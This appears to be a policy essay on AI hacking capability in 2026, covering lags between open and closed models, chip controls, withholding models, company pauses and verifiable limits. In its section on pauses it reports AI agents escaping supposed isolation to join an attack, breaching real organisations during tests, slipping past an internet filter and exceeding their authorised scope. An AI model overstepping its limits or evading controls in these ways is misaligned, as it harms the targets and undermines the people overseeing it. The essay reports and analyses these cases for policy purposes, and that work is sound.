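AISI's headline estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag of V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older. Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four months for open-weight models in general. The estimates differ because they are based on different tests, and a long attack seems to expose weaknesses that short tasks miss.

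A lag of a few months makes a substantial difference in capability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can reliably complete tasks about a third to a little over half as long as those the leading model can.

If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because the models it compared came before the April jump. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months of June. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen scored American and Chinese models as attackers. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account,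 reports that nine of the 18 models were Chinese and that only Mythos completed an entire attack without help. So the Chinese models in that test had not caught up by the summer. Booz Allen predicted that most of the other models would catch up within six months, though it sells the kind of work that its report urges the government to spend more on.

Meanwhile, closed models kept improving. AISI's next test network, Zero Energy, was hardened with signed or encrypted traffic, automated protection on each machine, and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI gave the models an objective but planted no route to it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168.

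AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and a misconfigured router gave the attackers a better start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it does mean that by December, defenders who had spent the summer preparing for Mythos Preview had to prepare for something stronger, with a new lag.

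### What defenders repaired

The partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

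Repairs were slower where volunteers had to make them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May, more than six weeks after the launch, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

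Anthropic points out that developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, so many patches were still to come, and that it probably missed some. It also says serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. But that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, which would make patching look faster than it was.

Businesses that could fix their own code did better. They patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a separate tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, which any business customer could use. This suggests that many defenders didn't need Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI found other signs of this. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for extensive searching, so older models might have found many of the same bugs for the same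 money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview gave them one minor flaw and four false alarms.

Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearest advance was in building attacks, and that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. If so, withholding the model was better targeted at attackers than it seemed, because attackers need both skills, while defenders can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But a model that can build an attack can also confirm that a flaw is real, which saves reviewers a lot of time, and defenders without access lost that help.

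By May, there were too few people to check reports and write patches. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that receives reports of AI-discovered flaws, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the government and infrastructure companies. The announcement gave no figures for how much faster anyone repaired the flaws. Another month of withholding the model would have helped the volunteers, but probably less than another hundred paid programmers would have.

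### What sets the length of the lag

A rival can reach a withheld capability by several routes, and the lag ends when the first of them succeeds. With Mythos Preview, the fastest route was independent discovery. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month, too soon for OpenAI to have copied Anthropic's model. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company trying to build a better programming assistant may therefore also build a more capable attacker, which Anthropic could not prevent by withholding its own model.

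Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that training requires, limits who can take this route. Distillation depends more on access to the original model's answers, so restricting access directly hinders it. Hardly anyone could buy answers from Mythos Preview.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry claim GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The claim fits the pattern, since both models were on general sale. If Z.ai did copy GPT-5.5, it did not copy all of its abilities, because AISI found GLM-5.2 no better at short hacking tasks than Opus 4.6.

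Theft of the weights could end the lag immediately, because the thief would have the model itself. Better tools can also shorten it. CBINEWS reports that Claude Sonnet scored 13 points on Booz Allen's test, against 80 for Mythos, but performed comparably to Mythos once the testers connected it to software that organises an attack and runs hacking programs. Nobody announces release dates for such tools, so comparing model release dates can make the lag look longer than it is.

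Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows how the routes add up. Give each one a yearly rate, so that a route with a rate of 0.5 takes two years on average. If the routes are independent, their rates sum to a total, and the average wait is one divided by that total. Take an invented example for a foreign spy agency:

- its own training, 0.40
- distillation, 0.25
- waiting for somebody else to publish a similar model, 0.20
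- theft, 0.10

The rates total 0.95 per year, so the average wait is 1/0.95 years, or almost 13 months. Ending distillation lowers the total to 0.70 and lengthens the wait to 17 months. Halving the rate of the agency's own training lowers the total to 0.75 and lengthens the wait to 16 months. Even if either measure works exactly as intended, it adds only three or four months because the other routes stay open.

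### Do American chip controls lengthen it?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to slow the training of models like these. It has changed the rules often. In January 2026 it stopped refusing licences by default for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and for weaker chips, and began judging applications from approved Chinese buyers case by case. Guidance in May kept a licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

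The controls seem to have some effect. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and their best published models trail in every comparison in the table above. If Moonshot obtained Nvidia chips illegally, as an American official alleges, it presumably couldn't lawfully get enough of the chips it wanted. Chips also matter after training. Moonshot recommends at least 64 of them to run Kimi K3, so a hospital can download the model and still be unable to use it.

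The most obvious counterevidence is that AISI's lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the controls were in force. Smugglers have evaded the controls. The controls also don't stop a foreign company from distilling an American model through an ordinary account, and Commey notes that they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. They don't make a single attack expensive either. At advertised prices, AISI's test runs on the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

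The shrinking lag shows that the controls haven't kept Chinese developers at a fixed distance. The controls may still be slowing them, but nobody knows how short the lag would be otherwise. The figures on drone exports also lacked such a baseline. Because the controls were loosened in January, a smaller lag in 2027 might come from better Chinese engineering or from more American chips.

The controls probably do lengthen the lag, though no one has measured by how much, and they slow a company that trains its own large models more than one that copies. They also bear on the futility argument differently from Anthropic's restraint, because Anthropic can withhold only its own model, while a limit on chips slows every Chinese developer that depends on American hardware.

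### Which groups wait longest

Attackers differ too much for a single six-month lag to describe them all. Commey's model treats three groups separately: defenders, sophisticated adversaries (such as spy agencies and organised criminals), and opportunistic attackers, who would misuse an AI model if it were easily available but won't put much effort into getting one. While a laboratory withholds its AI model, each group finds a substitute at its own constant yearly rate, λ. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*).

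If the laboratory releases the model at once, every group has it at once. What release adds for a group after one year is therefore the chance that the group would otherwise still be waiting, multiplied by how useful the model is to it. Commey's baseline rates are 0.70 for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries. If a full unit of capability is worth 1 to everybody, the results are these:

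| Group | Yearly rate | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 50% | *e*^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 13 months | 61% | *e*^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0 | Almost 1 |

With these numbers, withholding hinders defenders more than it hinders spies, which is a reason to publish. But opportunistic attackers, in the bottom row, gain the most from release because they had no other way to get the capability. The best argument for withholding is therefore that it keeps the capability from people like the angry teenager in Smith's essay, and that argument holds even if every major government already has an equivalent.

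The first two rows also assume that the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders. In Commey's own baseline, it is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which brings the figures closer together, at 0.43 and 0.47. If the model were over 28 per cent more useful to adversaries, release would add more to them than to defenders. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview improved most at building attacks, which suggests that this is plausible.

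Project Glasswing gave the best-placed defenders immediate access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it could not help those Anthropic left out. Hugging Face had a substitute during July's attack only because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2.

Commey also extends the model to compare four policies: keeping a model closed, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. The comparison weighs misuse, the benefits of openness and the drawback of being unable to take a model back. With the baseline numbers, the head start is slightly better than publication with safeguards. Publication with safeguards is best in 44 per cent of 2,048 other combinations of inputs, and the head start is best in 31 per cent.

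These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 32 per cent of cases when the ranges are wider and in only 8 per cent when they are narrower. Someone using the model can get nearly any policy recommendation by choosing the ranges.

### The chance that defenders finish first

A simpler part of the model can be used to answer a question Anthropic faced in April. Suppose selected defenders get an AI model now, with exclusive access for a window of τ years. They finish turning that access into working protection at a yearly rate μ, while adversaries find a substitute at rate λ. The defenders win if they finish before the window closes and before the adversaries find a substitute.

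For the defenders to win at a particular moment *t*, two things must happen. They must finish just then, which has probability density μ*e*^(−μ*t*), and the adversaries must still be empty-handed, which has probability *e*^(−λ*t*). Multiplying these and adding up over every moment in the window gives

∫₀^τ μ*e*^(−μ*t*) *e*^(−λ*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win if the window never closed. The second is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

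Take a window of six months and defenders who need three months on average, so τ = 0.5 and μ = 4. At Commey's adversary rate of 0.95:

- The first factor is 4/4.95 = 0.808.
- The second is 1 − *e*^(−2.475) = 0.916.
- The chance is 0.808 × 0.916 = 0.74.

If the adversaries need only four months on average, λ is 3. The factors become 4/7 = 0.571 and 1 − *e*^(−3.5) = 0.970, and the chance falls to 0.55. The next table keeps the six-month window and varies how long defenders take.

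| Average time defenders need | Adversaries need almost 13 months on average | Adversaries need 4 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 96% | 90% |
| 6 weeks | 88% | 72% |
| 3 months | 74% | 55% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 60% | 43% |
| 12 months | 32% | 22% |

Against the faster adversaries, doubling the window from six months to a year raises the figure from 55 per cent to only 57, while halving the time defenders need raises it to 72. Once a laboratory has withheld a model for some months, it can do more good by paying for patches than by withholding the model longer.

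All these inputs are illustrative, including Commey's. Nobody has measured how long a spy agency takes to find an adequate substitute. AISI's four to seven months is the time between two release dates, and an agency might have an unpublished model much sooner, or need months to make a published one useful. Which row of the table applies is just as uncertain. Anthropic's two weeks is the time to write a patch, but a hospital that installs updates once a year belongs in the bottom row.

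The formula also describes a single representative defender. It leaves out patches that don't work, uneven installation and leaks by the partners, but also any substitutes that other defenders find in the meantime. A 74 per cent chance for one system can still leave many others open, and an attacker may need only one.

The calculation also assumes constant rates, so an adversary that is still searching is as likely to succeed in the first week as in any later one. In practice, substitutes often become available to everybody on the same day, when a company publishes a model. Suppose the adversaries get theirs exactly four months after the window opens, instead of after four months on average. Defenders who need three months on average then have a 74 per cent chance of finishing first, not 55, because no adversary can get a substitute early. Defenders who knew the date could also plan for it,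 but in April 2026 neither Anthropic nor its partners knew when the first open-weight model to equal Mythos Preview would appear.

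## Pauses in AI development and the demand that rivals pause too

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most people but kept developing new models. A developer that pauses development gives up more than one that withholds a model, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. Anthropic accepted that risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks that dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment.

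### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason that resembles the futility argument but goes further. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. In Hirschman's terms this is perversity rather than futility, since the pause would leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

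Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had proved hard to tell when a model had reached one of its danger levels. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have resolved this, but they take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. It also looked impossible for one company to provide some of the safeguards for the higher levels, such as protecting model weights from the most capable spy agencies. A promise to pause until those safeguards existed could have meant pausing indefinitely.

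The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a sensible strategy in an assurance game, but if every company waits until it is confident about the others, none will go first. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

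PC Gamer summed up the new position by asking what the point of Anthropic being careful is if the competition is letting AI off the leash. Critics can find a good answer in Anthropic's own account of what the old policy achieved. The policy bound only Anthropic, but within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic says the same principles helped to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, its rivals copied the easier part. Writing a framework takes staff time, while a long pause could make a company lose its place at the front, and Anthropic never tested whether anyone would follow it into one.

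The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast to stop himself steering towards the Sirens, and it worked because he couldn't undo the knots. Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever it liked, so rivals always had reason to doubt the promise. The company rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected the rules to be hardest to follow.

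### The pauses of August and September

Within six months, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their own models had misbehaved, without waiting for others to do the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined July's attack on Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

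OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's September pause was broader, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

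| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, by 31 August | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, along with outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident that it had added enough safeguards |

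Reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

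It isn't clear when OpenAI's September pause ended. The pause had covered evaluations like AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI had published that test by December, so at least part of the pause was probably over by then.

There is no sign that rivals stopped because OpenAI had. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. But the launches don't show that rivals sped up either, since both companies had presumably trained the models well before. To detect a response, an outsider would need to know how much computing power each company used for new training during those weeks.

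Whether the pauses were worthwhile also depends little on what rivals did. OpenAI paused to keep its own agents under control, and it got that benefit even if Google kept training models. The August pauses probably did it little harm, because it began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the last of them. They also achieved less than OpenAI must have hoped, since another agent got past its controls less than a month later.

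### Proposals to slow down together

A pause long enough to solve such problems would put a company at a much greater disadvantage. In September, Amodei called for joint action. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. A letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for joint restraint.

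Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI in the post. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

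Altman's promise is a small piece of evidence against the futility argument, because one company acted first and its main competitor agreed to follow. But a company that hosts an evaluator on site gives up only some secrecy, and the arrangement slows it very little. Nobody made a matching promise about the second step. That step is also harder to carry out, since competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law unless the government permits it.

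President Trump showed no interest in slowing down. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote another of his statements, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" However, on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press. These measures may help a company notice that it ought to pause, but they don't require a pause.

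The third step depends mainly on the United States and China. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. It isn't clear whether that exchange took place. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. It doesn't limit what either side builds, but regular talks between officials would make it easier to negotiate limits later.

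How much those talks could achieve depends partly on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that it isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and blame much of the talk of a race on American technology companies with an interest in it. If they are right, American restraint could still help to prevent a race. But their evidence is mostly about what China does in public, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a government can hide.

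### How restraint could change a rival's choice

A pause can make a rival less afraid of being left behind. It can also give the rival evidence of the danger, since a company that gives up sales presumably believes its own warnings. Both effects depend on the rival believing that the pause is real.

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about reassuring rivals over how a state would use powerful AI, rather than deciding not to build it, but the four kinds of costly signal it describes also apply to pauses.

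| Signal | When the state pays | An example with AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | It publicly promises that it will use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. | A state that dominates the world may not care about its reputation. |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | It pays researchers to make its models follow published rules. | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid suspicion. |
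| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | It commits itself to funding that research every year. | An aggressive state would keep paying until it was ready to act. |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | It houses AI chips in another country, which can seize them if it breaks its promise. | The chips may be worth less than what it could gain by breaking the promise. |

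An invented example shows why the second and third kinds work badly here. Suppose a peaceful state with powerful AI gets 10 by leaving its rivals alone, and an aggressive state gets 100 by crushing them. If a frightened rival attacks before the AI is ready, either state gets −20. Now suppose either state can calm the rival with a gesture that lowers its own payoff by 15. The peaceful state would end up with 10 − 15 = −5, which is better than −20, so it makes the gesture. The aggressive state would end up with 100 − 15 = 85, so it makes the gesture too, and the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces. A gesture that requires a larger sacrifice makes matters worse. If it lowered the payoff by 35, the peaceful state would end up with −25 and would rather risk the attack, while the aggressive state would still make the gesture and end up with 65.

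A penalty that depends on later behaviour can work better. If the state loses 95 only when it crushes its rivals, then crushing them is worth 5 to the aggressive state and leaving them alone is worth 10. But the penalty has to grow with the gain from crushing them. If powerful AI raised that gain from 100 to 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 990. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem. It also describes a type shift problem, in which the state's leaders may be replaced, or may change their minds once domination is within reach.

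The paper's most concrete proposal is for the United States to house its chips abroad. It could still use them over the internet, so it would lose little while it behaved well. A sufficiently powerful United States might retake them by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, before the host country could destroy them. The paper concedes that such ideas are far outside ordinary policy and that Washington is very unlikely to accept them today. Weaker measures might still be enough, because a rival that doubts whether AI could ever bring such power needs less reassurance.

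A pause has one advantage over money spent for show. Losing six months of progress hurts a company determined to win more than one content to share the lead, so the determined company would find a long pause harder to fake. A two-week pause would do little harm to either. Whatever the pause's length, a rival also has to be able to tell that the work has stopped, which nobody outside OpenAI could easily do in September.

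Sharing safety research avoids most of these problems. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligent AI, so a state that finds a way to keep such systems under control has good reason to publish it. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This made Americans safer even if the Soviet Union went on building missiles. The analogy is limited because a method that makes AI obey its owner also makes it more useful to a hostile government, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

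### Limits that a rival could check

Signals might buy a few months of trust. For anything longer, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that governments would have to be able to check on one another. A state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so it will keep going slowly only if it is confident that its rivals are slow too. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and he builds on their plan:

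1. Governments prohibit anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation.
2. They move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training or tampering with them.
4. Governments track the production of new chips, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
5. They restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less computation or on scattered chips.
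6. Each country lets the others verify that it is doing all this.

People could still use existing models, as long as none of them could cause a catastrophe or help build a model that could.

The plan partly works around the lack of a physical test for AI systems by having inspectors mostly count chips and monitor their use. It concentrates on training because training is easier to detect. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run afterwards. A government also can't prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on many machines.

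Enemies have accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for two decades.

Some of the tools for verifying a pause already exist. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They give their lowest readiness rating to chips that would report their own location or block prohibited work. Governments could therefore start tracking chips now, but they can't yet rely on controls built into the chips. Barnett and colleagues also suggest a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would be easier to verify because a rival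 would only have to see that a few enormous factories were idle.

### What would make the plan infeasible

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take the option away. Some are reversible. For example, a government that refuses inspections this year might accept them after a disaster. The clearest example of an irreversible development is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model whose weights anyone can copy. Smuggling and ordinary sales could also spread chips too widely for anyone to find them all, and companies are learning to train one model across many separate clusters, each of which might be too small to attract an inspector.

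Better algorithms are the hardest problem, because they steadily reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs. The estimates that Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. Suppose that training such a model takes 100,000 chips today and that inspectors can't find a cluster of eight. The number of chips must then fall by a factor of 12,500:

- At threefold a year, this takes ln 12,500 / ln 3 = 8.6 years.
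- At sixtyfold a year, it takes ln 12,500 / ln 60 = 2.3 years.

This is the reason for restricting research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that researchers were complying. About half of the innovations behind two well-known models came from work that used fewer than eight advanced chips, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers still need big clusters to learn which ideas matter, and inspectors can find those. There are also few people to watch. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many could advance the frontier.

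Scher catalogues 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors who work inside AI companies, and interviews with researchers. Many have precedents. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the treaty on chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has ever done so. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut work on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but admits this is speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would turn the 2.3 and 8.6 years above into 23 and 86. Progress might slow less than that, because the people who continued in secret could be among the most able. If AI systems take over most of the research, watching people will matter much less.

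Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. That is a good argument for tracking chips, which costs relatively little and which governments can stop if the danger proves exaggerated. It is a weaker argument for policing research, because it applies equally in any year, and people who would face interviews and search warrants for studying restricted mathematics could fairly ask for better evidence first.

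### Would a pause put a less careful developer in front?

Until governments can check on each other, a company or country that pauses for long does so alone, and Anthropic's warning about the developers with the weakest protections applies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead of China because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety when the danger was greatest.

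Aschenbrenner was therefore recommending a kind of pause, but a later one, once the United States was ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this pause would ever happen. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would be under control, and that China might attack rather than let the United States get so far ahead. Fear of a careless rival can also lead a responsible developer to cut corners, which removes the reason for protecting it.

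A hypothetical example shows what the disagreement depends on. A careful company and a careless one are competing to build a very powerful AI system. Each company adds to the total risk of catastrophe by the chance that it gets there first, multiplied by the risk if it does.

| What happens | Chance that the careful company is first | Risk if it is | Risk if the careless company is first | Total risk |
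|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 70% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| The careful company pauses and keeps much of its lead | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| It pauses and loses more of its lead | 40% | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| It loses as much, but its rival becomes more careful | 40% | 5% | 15% | 11% |

With these numbers, if the rival does not change, pausing is safer as long as the careful company keeps at least a 47 per cent chance of being first. The last row shows that even a modest change in the rival can matter more than the lost lead.

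Each column corresponds to something that people could find out. The first depends on how long the pause is compared with the lead. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, so a two-week pause would use up little of a lead that size, and a six-month pause most or all of it. The second depends on whether developers make their models safer during a pause. OpenAI could publish how often its agents broke their limits before and after the August pause. The breach of 20 September is a bad sign. The third depends on whether the rival is less careful, which companies tend to assume about one another. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations in 2026. If both companies let evaluators in, as they have promised, outsiders will be able to compare them more fairly.

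The hardest thing to learn is whether a rival changes course because of the pause. That would require knowing how much computing power the rival used for training before and during the pause. Embedded evaluators might be able to find this out at American companies, but doing so in China would take something like the chip tracking that Barnett proposes.
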